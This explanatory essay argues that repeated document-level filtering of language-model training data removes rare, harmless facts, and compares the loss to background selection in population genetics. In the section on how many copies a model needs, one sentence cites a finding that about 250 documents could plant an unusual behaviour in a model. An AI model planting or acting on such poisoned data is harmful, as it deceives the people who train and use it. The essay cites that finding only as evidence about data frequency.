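# How repeated data filtering loses rare but useful knowledge

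## Data filters, rare facts and repeated rounds

Developers use data filtering to remove weapons instructions, abuse, spam and badly written pages from the text used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most filters accept or reject whole documents, so a rejected document's harmless content is lost too. This hardly matters when thousands of other documents repeat that content, but when only two or three do, the filter may determine whether a model learns it at all. A similar process occurs in population genetics, where selection against harmful gene variants also removes harmless and useful variants on the same chromosomes. By analogy, small losses of rare knowledge could build up when filtering is repeated.

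*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built to keep text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and prints a few randomly chosen documents that the filter removed. One is Wikipedia's article on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament, which mentions that COVID-19 ended the tournament after one day. Removing the article also removed its explanation of how the conference ranked its teams that season. After 14 games each, the teams were split into a top five, a next five and a bottom four. They played their last four games within these groups, and no team could be seeded outside its group's range.

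Nothing in that is dangerous, and few other pages are likely to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues do not report which words triggered the filter, but it was probably the mention of the pandemic. A flagged passage is text that causes a filter to remove a document, and a carrier document is one that states a given fact. The article was a carrier document for the seeding rule, so the filter removed one copy of the rule because of a remark about something else.

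### How a filter decides

A training corpus is the text a model learns from, and most of it usually comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered them with rules against spam phrases and heavy repetition. It also removed near-identical documents, keeping only the most recent from each cluster. If forty sites reprint the same press release, a fact found only in that release goes from forty documents to one.

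The corpus behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) holds 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, PDF files and model-written text. Each web document must pass a list of blocked sites, a language check and a classifier for sensitive content. Two models also grade its quality, and only documents with a high grade stay.

The simplest filter is a list of keywords. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky biology, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. Their filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. The stronger version removes every flagged document, which eliminated 8.42% of a corpus of 410 million documents, or about 35 million. The terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which also appear in many harmless documents.

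A classifier is more discriminating. It is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a document is to belong to the unwanted class, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. The weaker version of the *Deep Ignorance* filter sent suspect documents from the final stage of training to a classifier with a threshold of 0.0105, so a score just over one per cent was enough for removal. The classifier read long documents in chunks, and if any chunk scored above the threshold, the whole document was removed. Even this weaker version removed the basketball article.

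Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, chose a threshold of 0.939 for a different classifier at Anthropic. The two figures are not comparable, since each classifier has its own scale. The amount of text each threshold removes matters more. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive settings mainly weakened the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. At their chosen setting, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, and none of the harmless tests showed a significant drop. This result supports filtering, but the harmless tests covered school and university subjects, code and general prose, so they provide little evidence about a fact that appears on only three web pages.

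A false negative is a harmful document that gets through a filter, and a false positive is a harmless document or passage that the filter removes. Lowering the filter's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted more false positives. On a test set weighted towards biology, their keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were targets.

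Filtering can also cause linked loss, in which a filter removes harmless content because it is in the same document as harmful content. Suppose a page with real instructions for growing a pathogen also contains one of the few accounts of a village's flood history. Removing the page is the correct decision, so a count of errors by document does not include the loss of the flood history. Even a filter with no false positives at the document level would cause this kind of loss.

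### The long tail

How much this matters depends on how many facts have few carriers, and most facts do. Facts in web text roughly follow a power law, in which a few facts appear in a great many places and a very large number appear in only a few. Researchers call these rare facts the long tail. The table shows an invented corpus with 100,000 facts, in which the most common fact has 100,000 carriers, the second has half as many, the third has a third as many, and so on.

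| Documents that state the fact | Number of facts | Share of all facts | Share of all statements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 or more | 10 | 0.01% | 24% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 90 | 0.09% | 19% |
| 100 to 999 | 900 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 10 to 99 | 9,000 | 9% | 19% |
| 1 to 9 | 90,000 | 90% | 19% |

Nine facts in ten are in the bottom row, and with fractions rounded down, half of all the facts appear in exactly one document. If each document states one fact and a filter removes 8.42% of documents at random, a fact stated in one document has an 8.4% chance of being lost. The chance is 0.7% for a fact stated in two documents and practically zero for one stated in ten. The corpus loses around 4,300 facts, of which about 4,200 appeared in only one document. Real filters are not random, and they tend to keep or remove documents that state the same fact together, because those documents tend to share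 a subject and vocabulary. Filtering can therefore remove more of the facts stated in several documents than this calculation suggests.

Counts from a real corpus look similar. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched 97 million educational web documents from FineWeb-Edu, a quality-filtered corpus, for pages that answered two sets of questions, one typed into Google by users and the other written from Wikipedia passages. A language model then checked that each page gave the answer. Most questions with at least one such page had 20 or fewer, and a third of the Google questions had none. People cared enough about the Google questions to search for the answers, so those facts are probably much less obscure than the rarest ones. The study has no matching count for the unfiltered web, so it cannot show how many answering pages the filter removed.

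*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on rare facts and reports that the field has no agreed definition of them. It treats low frequency as necessary for a fact to count as rare, but not sufficient, and sorts rare knowledge into four overlapping kinds. Knowledge can be rare because of its language or dialect, because it concerns places with little presence online, or because it is specialised, such as knowledge of rare diseases or the procedural rules of lower courts. It can also be rare because it is too new for the corpus or so old that few people discuss it. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* is most likely to remove the specialised kind, because an article on an obscure infection uses much the same words as an article on a biological weapon.

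Badhe and colleagues also describe four ways that models lose rare facts. During training, a fact's expected influence on the model is proportional to its frequency, and more common material overwrites the weak signal. Inside the model, frequent patterns interfere with infrequent ones. Later tuning rewards vague answers to obscure questions, and the software that picks the next word often cuts off unlikely candidates, which may include the right one. Filtering happens before all four, so if it removes the last text containing a fact, the model never trains on that fact.

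### How many copies a model needs

Models know common facts better than rare ones. By 2023, Kandpal and colleagues had shown that a model's accuracy on a question closely tracks the number of training documents about it. Recent studies measure this relation more precisely, often by inventing facts so that researchers know exactly how many documents contain each one.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts about things that do not exist, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote many paraphrases of each fact and inserted them into the training text at controlled rates, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures per fact in their main experiments. With no exposures, models answered at about the level of chance. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve,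 halving the number of copies lowers accuracy by about the same amount whether a fact starts with a thousand copies or twenty. But a filter that removes 8% of documents will remove close to 8% of a thousand copies, while a fact with only three copies will lose either none or at least a third of them.

Copies of a fact in one language barely help a model answer questions about it in another. In a model with 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned), seeing a fact in Arabic helped with answering in English only about 1% as much as seeing it in English did, and the same was true in reverse. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was still only about 6%. If a fact has one English copy and thirty Arabic ones, the smaller model will therefore answer English questions about it little better than if it had seen only the English copy.

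A carrier also has to state the fact, not just name its subject. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compares how cleanly models encode a relation, such as the one between a country and its currency, with counts from the training data. How often the two terms appeared together predicted this better (a correlation of 0.82) than how often the subject appeared (0.66).

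Outside controlled experiments, accuracy falls gradually as the literature on a topic shrinks. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. Quality followed an S-shaped curve in model size and topic size combined. At the bottom of the curve models invented nearly everything, and at the top quality levelled off. In between, topics with a tenth as much literature scored about 0.08 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, a filter that halved the text on a topic would lower the score by 0.02 to 0.03. This is an average over whole topics, however, so it can hide the complete loss of individual facts.

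There is also evidence that learning can drop sharply when a source's share of the training data falls below a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied their share. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. In one run, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

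Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity, *M*, which training allocates wherever it reduces prediction errors most. A unit of capacity used for a fact reduces errors in proportion to how often that fact comes up. A unit used for general web text has a benefit that shrinks as the model grows, roughly as 1/*M*^(α+1), where α describes how quickly larger models improve. A fact is worth storing only when it is frequent enough to exceed that benefit, so the threshold frequency falls as models get bigger. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 for this decline and measured 1.152. They found the same pattern in three families of public models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

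Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, argues that the number of copies matters more than their share of the corpus, the opposite of what a frequency threshold would suggest. He cites a finding that about 250 documents could plant an unusual behaviour in a model, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the biggest models had read twenty times as much text. That finding need not conflict with the results of Gu, Lyu and colleagues. On the exponent they measured, going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would lower the threshold frequency about 35-fold, which more than makes up for a twentyfold dilution. This is an extrapolation, and planting a behaviour is a different task from teaching a fact, but it is consistent with bigger models, trained on more text, still needing a similar number of copies.

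The budgeting account also implies that filtering can help the facts that remain, because they make up a larger share of a smaller corpus. When Gu, Lyu and colleagues randomly removed half of a set of Wikipedia biographies and kept the set's share of the mixture fixed, the model learned four times as many facts. An ordinary filter has a much smaller effect. Removing 8.42% of documents raises the frequency of everything left by about 9%, which could lift a fact from just below the threshold to above it but would not make up for losing one of the only two documents that contain a fact.

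Language models are likely to get rare facts wrong even without filtering. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that for arbitrary facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong. Each fact that a filter cuts to a single copy adds to the number that appear once.

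Better reasoning also can't supply a missing fact. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, chosen so that reasoning would not help. Larger models could answer more obscure questions. Newer models could not do so more than older ones of the same size, even though they scored higher on reasoning tests. Improvements in model design therefore can't be relied on to restore the knowledge that a filter removes.

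### Three ways filtering repeats

The discussion so far assumes that the filter runs once. A round is one cycle of building a corpus, filtering it and passing the result on to the next corpus or model. One round can lead to another in at least three ways.

Developers often build new corpora from filtered ones. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, applies its own quality filter to the Turkish part of FineWeb2, which had already been filtered. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) draws on three collections descended from Common Crawl, keeps their existing filters and adds more. One added filter deletes any document that shares a run of thirteen tokens with a test question, so that the model cannot learn the answers in advance. It removed 2.3 million whole documents, including any text in them unrelated to the test questions. *Deep Ignorance* also filters a web collection that had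 already passed a quality filter.

Running the same filter again on the same documents removes nothing more. Loss accumulates only when a later filter uses different criteria or new text has been added. If five filters act independently and each removes a tenth of the documents it receives, 59% of the documents remain, and a fact found in only one document has a 41% chance of being lost.

Models also generate training text for other models. The recipe in *It's All Training* (2026) uses only generated text, and the seed documents for that text determine which facts the resulting models can learn. If a filter removes the only seed that contains a fact, the fact will be missing from the generated text and from the models trained on it. Developers can also filter the generated text itself. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) followed small models through repeated rounds of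 training on filtered, model-generated text and found that some filters, especially those that favour typical-looking text, made rare words disappear faster.

Finally, developers change their filters. The two versions in *Deep Ignorance* removed 4.96% and 9.36% of the documents used in the last stage of training, so a developer who switched from the weaker to the stronger would remove nearly twice as many documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Developers may also use an old filter to train a new one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on documents that their keyword list had selected. None of these studies follows one developer through several rounds of tightening, and how often developers tighten filters this way is an open question.

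One proposal is to treat such rounds as generations and use population genetics to predict what they lose. It combines separate lines of research that no published study appears to have joined. The filtering experiments compare models after a single round. Work on models that learn from one another's output already borrows from genetics. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes the loss of rare words as drift, the random change in frequency that occurs because each generation is a finite sample of the last. Gilestro extends the analogy with a table that matches real data added to each generation with immigrants, and the merging of trained models with sexual reproduction. The table omits background selection, which is the loss of harmless genetic variation through selection against harmful variants elsewhere in the genome. This process is the closest to what happened to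 the basketball article.

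## How selection against harmful genes removes harmless variation

A chromosome is a long molecule of DNA, and parents pass on large stretches of it intact. A mutation changes the DNA at one site, which creates a new version of that site, called an allele or a variant. Many variants do not affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Harmful variants reduce that number, and the selection coefficient *s* measures by how much. If *s* is 0.02, carriers leave 2% fewer offspring on average, so the variant tends to become rarer each generation until it disappears.

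Haploid organisms, such as bacteria, have one copy of each chromosome, while diploid organisms, such as humans and fruit flies, have two, one from each parent. When a diploid makes eggs or sperm, its two copies of a chromosome exchange segments. This exchange, called recombination, can separate a variant from the variants it arose beside. Some haploid organisms also recombine when they mate.

### One harmless variant

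Suppose a harmless mutation arises in a haploid population of 10,000, on a chromosome that already carries a harmful mutation with an *s* of 0.02. Every copy of the harmless mutation is inherited together with the harmful one, which reduces fitness by 2%. The expected number of copies of the harmless mutation therefore falls by 2% a generation and halves about every 35 generations.

In practice, a new mutation will probably vanish much sooner, because it starts as a single copy whose carrier may leave no offspring. In *The Effect of Deleterious Mutations on Neutral Molecular Variation*, Charlesworth, Morgan and Charlesworth (1993) introduced the term "background selection" for the loss of harmless variation caused by selection against harmful mutations. They estimated that a typical harmful mutation in fruit flies survives about 50 generations in an infinitely large population, and under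 10 in a population of a million.

The harmless variant can outlast the harmful one near it only if recombination first moves it to another copy of the chromosome. If recombination separates the two with probability *r* per generation, and selection acts against the pair at rate *s*, the chance that they separate before selection removes them is roughly *r*/(*r* + *s*). When *r* and *s* are both 0.02, that chance is one half. If the sites are so close together that *r* is 0.0001, and *s* is still 0.02, it is about 1 in 200.

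### Populations without recombination

The simplest case to calculate is a haploid population that never recombines. Let *U* be the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, each of which reduces fitness by the same fraction *s*, and let *m* be the average number that a genome carries. Selection removes a fraction *s* of these mutations each generation and mutation adds *U* more, so *m* becomes *m*(1 − *s*) + *U*. The average stops changing when *ms* = *U*, which gives *m* = *U*/*s*.

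The number of harmful mutations per genome follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events. Its mean is *U*/*s*, so the fraction of genomes with no harmful mutations is exp(−*U*/*s*), where exp(*x*) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power *x*. If *U* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.02, the average genome carries half a harmful mutation and 61% of genomes carry none.

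Neher (2013) explains in *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* that the whole population ultimately descends from the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations. All other lines of descent eventually die out. For long-term ancestry, a population of 10,000 therefore behaves like one of about 6,100. This smaller number is its effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by drift at the same rate.

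Geneticists often measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen genomes differ at a given site. For harmless variants, this chance is proportional to effective population size, so it also falls to 61% of what it would be without harmful mutations. The fraction that remains is called the retention ratio, *B*.

Doubling *U* in the example lowers *B* from 0.61 to 0.37. Stronger selection raises *B*. If each mutation reduces fitness by 10% instead of 2%, *B* rises to 0.90, because selection removes harmful mutations before many genomes carry one. In this model, frequent, mild mutations cause the most linked loss, but the formula stops working when the mutations are too mild.

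Selection against harmful mutations reduces the variety present at any one time, but doesn't change the long-run rate at which harmless mutations replace older versions. A new harmless variant has only a 61% chance of starting on a genome free of harmful mutations, but if it does, it competes with 6,100 genomes instead of 10,000, so its chance of fixation (spreading to the entire population) is proportionally higher. The two effects cancel because the surviving genomes leave enough offspring to refill the population.

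Charlesworth and colleagues derived the version for diploids, which have two copies of each site. A harmful mutation on one copy usually reduces fitness less than a mutation on both. In the diploid formulas, *s* is the reduction in fitness from a mutation on both copies, and *h*, the dominance coefficient, is the share of that reduction that one copy causes, so a mutation on one copy reduces fitness by *sh*. The number of new harmful mutations per diploid individual, *U*₂, is twice the number per genome copy. The mutation-free fraction of genome copies is exp(−*U*₂/(2*sh*)). With *sh* at 0.02, they calculated a *B* of 0.78 for a *U*₂ of 0.01, and 0.08 for a *U*₂ of 0.1.

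They checked this with simulations of 1,024 sites where harmful mutations could occur and 25 harmless sites in the middle. After letting harmful mutations build up to a steady level, they introduced a new variant at each harmless site and followed it until it disappeared or reached fixation. In a population of 3,200 with a *U*₂ of 0.01, 76 of 500,000 variants reached fixation. Diversity was 73% of the level expected without selection, close to the predicted 78%.

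The number of variable sites fell less, to 89%. Most new variants disappear within a few generations whatever chromosome they are on, so background selection changes their number only slightly. It mainly removes variants that would otherwise have become common, and these contribute most to diversity.

### What recombination changes

Recombination weakens the effect by giving harmless variants time to move. For a haploid population in which harmful mutations arise at rate *U* at a site, or a tight cluster of sites, at recombination rate *r* from the harmless one, the retention ratio is

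*B* = exp(−*Us*/(*s* + *r*)²).

*A quantitative genetic model of background selection in humans* (Buffalo and Kern, 2024) derives the exponent using Alan Robertson's argument, which treats linked selection as an additional source of drift. About a fraction *U*/*s* of chromosomes carry the harmful mutation, and carrying it changes fitness by *s*, so the variance in fitness is about *s*² × *U*/*s*, or *Us*. By chance, a harmless variant will be slightly more common on chromosomes with the harmful mutation or on those without it. Selection then changes the variant's frequency in the same direction each generation until the harmful copies are gone or recombination has broken the association, which takes about 1/(*s* + *r*) generations. The changes add up over that time, and because drift is measured by variance, the factor 1/(*s* + *r*) is squared. Multiplying this square by *Us* gives the exponent.

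With no recombination, the formula reduces to the expected exp(−*U*/*s*). In the running example, *B* rises from 0.61 at *r* = 0 to 0.88 at *r* = *s* and 0.99 at *r* = 5*s*. A harmful site therefore mainly affects neighbouring sites within a recombination distance of about *s*.

Real chromosomes have harmful mutations at many distances from a harmless site. Richard Hudson and Norman Kaplan published a formula in 1995 that adds up the single-site effects across a window of chromosome centred on the harmless site. It uses the window's map length, *R*, which is the average number of exchanges within the window per generation. *Interference limits resolution of selection pressures from linked neutral diversity* (Good, Walczak and colleagues, 2013) gives the haploid form, and *Background Selection From Unlinked Sites Causes Nonindependent Evolution of Deleterious Mutations* (Matheson and Masel,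 2024) gives the diploid form. The examples in the table use a *U* or *U*₂ of 0.01, a fitness loss per copy of 0.02, an *r* of 0.02 and an *R* of 0.1.

| Position of the harmful sites | Haploid *B* | Example | Diploid *B* | Example |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Anywhere, with no recombination | exp(−*U*/*s*) | 0.61 | exp(−*U*₂/2*sh*) | 0.78 |
| All at recombination rate *r* | exp(−*Us*/(*s* + *r*)²) | 0.88 | exp(−*U*₂*sh*/2(*sh* + *r*)²) | 0.94 |
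| Spread evenly over a window of map length *R* | exp(−2*U*/(2*s* + *R*)) | 0.87 | exp(−*U*₂/(2*sh* + *R*)) | 0.93 |

The diploid values are higher because *U*₂ counts mutations on two genome copies and each chromosome receives only half of them.

When the window is long enough for *R* to be much larger than *s*, the haploid formula becomes exp(−2*U*/*R*), which does not depend on how harmful each mutation is. Li and Berg (2026), in *Background selection in recombining genomes and its consequences*, explain this with a block of chromosome around the harmless site, short enough that selection usually acts before recombination breaks it up. Milder mutations survive longer, so more chromosomes carry one at any moment, but recombination also has more time to act, so the block is shorter. These two effects cancel, and the block carries 2*U*/*R* harmful mutations on average whatever the value of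 *s*.

Recombination can greatly reduce the loss of variation. For the simulated chromosome with a *U*₂ of 0.1, the formula gives a *B* of 0.08 with no recombination, 0.49 with one exchange every ten generations and 0.91 with one every generation. Charlesworth and colleagues detected no loss in the last case.

But recombination helps only when the two chromosomes differ. When a plant fertilises itself, the two copies it recombines are often identical, and swapping identical segments changes nothing. Charlesworth and colleagues simulated populations of 1,600 with a *U*₂ of 0.5 spread over five chromosomes. Populations that self-fertilised half the time kept 90% of the expected diversity. Those that always self-fertilised kept 10%, even though their chromosomes exchanged segments just as often.

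### Harmful mutations on other chromosomes

An organism that dies before reproducing passes on none of its chromosomes, so harmful mutations can remove even unlinked harmless variants. A harmful mutation stays associated with an unlinked variant only briefly, because a parent that passes on the mutation is equally likely to pass on either copy of the unlinked site (an *r* of one half). But a genome has far more unlinked sites than closely linked ones.

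For a diploid population, Matheson and Masel give the retention ratio *B* from unlinked sites as exp(−8*Ush*). Unlike the long-window formula, this one predicts more loss when each mutation is more harmful. For humans, they use an estimate of at least 2.1 new harmful mutations per person, with an *sh* of about 0.01. Setting *U* to 2.1 gives a *B* of 0.85.

That figure may overstate the loss. When *r* is one half, Robertson's argument gives an exponent of 4*U*₂*sh*, which matches the formula only if *U* counts mutations per genome copy. The human rate would then be 1.05 and *B* would be 0.92. Matheson and Masel simulated a genome of 23 chromosomes with two exchanges on each, or 46 in all, for which the linked formula gives exp(−2.1/46), or 0.96. By either estimate, the unlinked loss is larger than this linked loss.

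Matheson and Masel's simulations supported the broader conclusion. Once the harmful mutation rate exceeded one, unlinked selection removed more harmless diversity than linked selection did, and a fivefold change in population size did not significantly change the proportion lost. The overall loss was somewhat smaller when harmful mutations were concentrated in a tenth of the genome, as they are in real genomes. An added chromosome that never received harmful mutations lost about as much diversity as the stretches between genes on the other chromosomes.

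### The early cull of rare variants

The retention ratio is an average, and losses differ between variants at different frequencies. According to Li and Berg, selection takes about 1/*s* generations to remove a chromosome with one harmful mutation, where *s* in their notation is the reduction in fitness from one copy. A variant younger than that may still be on a chromosome that selection will eventually remove. Older variants have mostly been through this selection already, so those that remain must have started on a stretch of chromosome without harmful mutations or reached one by recombination.

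Young variants are also rare, because drift takes time to make anything common. Li and Berg used this link to express the loss in terms of a variant's frequency *q* in a diploid population of *N* individuals:

*B*(*q*) = exp(−λ(1 − exp(−4*Nsq*))),

where λ is the average number of harmful mutations in the block around the variant. At very low frequencies the inner exponential is close to one and *B*(*q*) is also near one, meaning almost no loss. Once *q* is well above 1/(4*Ns*), the cull is complete and *B*(*q*) settles at exp(−λ).

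In a population of 10,000, which has 20,000 copies of each chromosome, with an *s* of 0.01 and an eventual *B* of 0.83, the number of harmless variants present in ten copies is 97% of what it would be without background selection. The figure falls to 89% for variants in 50 copies and 83% for those in 200. A survey of the rarest variants would therefore find little sign of background selection, even though it removes a sixth of the common ones. In simulations, the formula worked well for values of *B* down to about 0.6, which covers nearly the whole human range.

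Li and Berg also looked at variants that affect a trait such as height or the risk of a disease. If selection always favours more of a trait, background selection reduces variation mainly at sites where selection is weak. At strongly selected sites, the surviving variants drift to higher frequencies than usual, which makes up for the ones that were lost. If selection favours an intermediate value, background selection can increase genetic variation, because stronger drift brings some variants to intermediate frequencies, where selection against them is weaker and they persist for longer. The largest increase was about 29%. Variation in traits therefore may not fall by the same factor as harmless variation.

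### How useful variants disappear

A beneficial mutation also starts as one copy on a random chromosome. Even with no harmful mutations nearby, a variant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of fixation, because drift removes most new variants while they are rare. "A ruby in the rubbish" (Peck, 1994) describes what happens when such a variant arises on a chromosome that already carries harmful mutations.

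In the haploid population described earlier, 61% of genomes are free of harmful mutations, and each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 2%. A variant with a 1% benefit therefore still leaves a genome with one harmful mutation at a 1% disadvantage. Without recombination, the useful variant can spread only from a mutation-free genome, so its overall chance of fixation falls from 2% to about 1.2%. If only 8% of genomes were mutation-free, the chance would be about 0.16%, and more than 90% of the useful variants that would otherwise have spread would be lost.

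A variant with a 5% advantage is much less vulnerable than a slightly useful one. On a genome with one harmful mutation, it still has a net advantage of 3%, so it can spread and carry the harmful mutation with it. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012) reports the same pattern in populations that recombine, where harmful neighbours interfere least with the most strongly favoured variants.

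A useful variant can also benefit from chance if it arises next to another useful one, which makes it more likely than usual to become fixed in the population. If it arises next to a harmful alternative, it is less likely to. *The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci* describes a method by Nick Barton that divides a population into its genetic backgrounds and calculates a new variant's chance of fixation on each. Overall the losses outweigh the gains, most of all when selection at the neighbouring site is much stronger than selection on the new variant.

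These are cases of Hill–Robertson interference, named after William Hill and Alan Robertson, who measured the effect in 1966. Comeron (2017), in *Background selection as null hypothesis in population genomics*, defines it as a reduction in how effectively selection acts at one site, caused by selection at nearby sites. It can also occur between useful mutations. If two useful mutations arise in different individuals, then without recombination their descendants compete and at most one of the mutations can spread to the whole population. Recombination can put both on one chromosome.

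Interference from selection against harmful variants can also leave a population with more of the mildest ones. It reduces the effective population size, which makes selection less effective because chance plays a larger part in which variants spread. *Effect of background selection against deleterious mutations on weakly selected linked variants* finds that background selection raises the rate at which slightly harmful mutations reach fixation and lowers the rate for beneficial ones.

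### Hitchhiking with a favoured variant

Harmless diversity can also disappear when a strongly beneficial variant nearby spreads. The harmless variants on its original chromosome spread with it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Versions on other chromosomes disappear unless recombination moves them onto the spreading chromosome in time. This process is called a selective sweep. LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection* describes one in a patient taking a drug against HIV. Within 161 days, a resistant virus had taken over and most of the earlier genetic diversity near the resistance mutation had gone.

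A sweep takes roughly log(*Ns*)/*s* generations, where *s* is now the size of the advantage and log is the natural logarithm. In a population of a million with a 1% advantage, that is about 900 generations, while drift alone would take on the order of a million generations to spread one harmless variant to the whole population. A faster sweep leaves less time for recombination to preserve neighbouring diversity. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* estimates that a variant with a 1% advantage can affect about 100,000 DNA letters around it in a fruit fly.

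Through hitchhiking, a selective sweep can make a rare harmless variant universal if the variant is on the chromosome carrying the beneficial mutation, whereas background selection at best leaves it to drift. Sweeps are also occasional. After one ends, new mutations slowly restore the lost diversity, and the next sweep may affect a different part of the genome. Background selection keeps diversity low continuously because harmful mutations arise all the time.

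### Measured losses

Li and Berg cite estimates that *B* averages about 0.83 in humans and is about 0.6 in the most affected parts of the genome. In fruit flies the average is about 0.3. The fly genome is more compact and has more sites where mutations do harm per unit of recombination. According to LibreTexts, flies lose between 77% and 89% of their harmless diversity to all kinds of linked selection, including sweeps.

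These are estimates from fitted models, since nobody can observe the same species without selection. The main evidence is that diversity is higher in parts of the genome that recombine more, a pattern that Comeron reports in most species studied. In one fruit fly analysis that Comeron reviews, a model of background selection explained 42% of the differences in diversity between 100,000-letter stretches of DNA. Adding sweeps improved the fit, but sweeps alone explained less than background selection alone.

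Early models of the human genome fitted the data only if harmful mutations were implausibly common. *Broad-scale variation in human genetic diversity levels is predicted by purifying selection* (2023) largely resolves this problem in its best models, which estimate harmful mutation rates well below the upper limit that other evidence allows. Other discrepancies remain, including in Buffalo and Kern's model, which fitted human diversity better than previous models did but gave the wrong rate of long-term change at the sites where selection is strictest.

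Estimates for humans may also leave out part of the loss. Some researchers measure background selection by comparing affected sites with sites they assume are unaffected. Matheson and Masel object that unlinked selection lowers diversity at both kinds of site, so the comparison cannot detect its effect.

### Where the formulas fail

The exponential formulas apply only when selection is strong compared with drift. A harmful mutation behaves almost like a harmless one, and has little effect on nearby variation, if the effective population size multiplied by the reduction in fitness from one copy of the mutation is below about one.

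The formulas can fail well before that point. Charlesworth and colleagues simulated a population of 1,600 without recombination, with a *U*₂ of 0.01 and each copy of a harmful mutation reducing fitness by only 0.002. The formula predicted a *B* of 0.08, but the simulation gave 0.98. The average chromosome carried 2.5 harmful mutations, so a chromosome with only one was fitter than most, and a harmless variant on it could become common before enough further mutations built up to remove it. In a population four times larger, the variant took longer to become common, and *B* fell to 0.18.

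Without recombination, a small population can also lose its last mutation-free genome by chance. The best remaining genomes then carry one harmful mutation, and later two, a process called Muller's ratchet. The derivation of exp(−*U*/*s*) assumes a stable mutation-free group, which the ratchet eliminates.

The ratio of *U* to *s* predicts diversity poorly when many mildly harmful variants on the same stretch of chromosome interfere with one another. Good and colleagues simulated 280 populations without recombination and found that, under such interference, populations with the same ratio could differ more than tenfold in the diversity they kept. The variance in fitness among individuals predicted diversity far better. A few strongly harmful mutations and a great many weak ones could leave almost identical patterns of harmless variation, so in these conditions researchers cannot tell from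 the pattern which kind of selection produced it.

Even when *B* is accurate, a smaller effective population size doesn't fully describe the effect of selection. Background selection leaves a higher proportion of rare variants, whereas a smaller population would have fewer variants at every frequency, in the same proportions. In Matheson and Masel's simulations with high mutation rates, harmful variants at different sites were also not independent of one another. A chromosome with a good or bad genetic background in one generation tended to have a similar one in the next, whereas the random changes caused by ordinary drift are independent from one generation to the next.

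## Applying the genetic model to documents

The genetic formulas depend on how often harmful variants arise, how strongly selection acts against them and how often recombination separates them from their neighbours. Applying the formulas to text requires a counterpart in the corpus for each quantity. The table lists the best candidates and rates each match as close, loose or broken.

| Genetics | Documents | Match | Reason |
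|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome | Document | Close | A filter that judges whole documents keeps or removes all their contents together |
| Harmless allele | Benign fact | Close | Each disappears with its last copy |
| Harmful allele | Flagged passage | Loose | A passage that one filter flags may pass another |
| New harmful mutations | Newly flagged passages | Loose | They appear only if someone changes the text or the filter |
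| Recombination | Restatement in another document | Loose | Restating a fact adds a copy and may distort it |
| Immigration | Fresh text | Loose | The web changes over time and contains model-written text |
| Reproduction | Reprinting or regenerating text | Broken | Many documents leave no copies, and nothing has to replace a removed one |
| Effective population size | No stable counterpart | Broken | It assumes that survivors refill the population for many generations |

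Charlesworth and colleagues found that the loss on a stretch of chromosome without recombination depends on the total rate of harmful mutation along it, so longer stretches lose more. Similarly, a filter that reads documents in chunks, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would remove a larger share of long documents than short ones. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of triggering removal of the whole document, the filter would remove 10% of ten-chunk documents and 39% of fifty-chunk ones. A fact that appears only in a long reference work would be at much greater risk than one that appears only in a short note.

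A benign fact corresponds to a harmless allele rather than a beneficial one, even if the fact is very useful. In genetics, a strongly beneficial variant can spread despite a harmful neighbour. But a fact's usefulness has no effect on a filter for dangerous content, so a valuable fact and a trivial one in the same document are equally likely to be removed. Quality filters are different, because useful content may raise a document's score.

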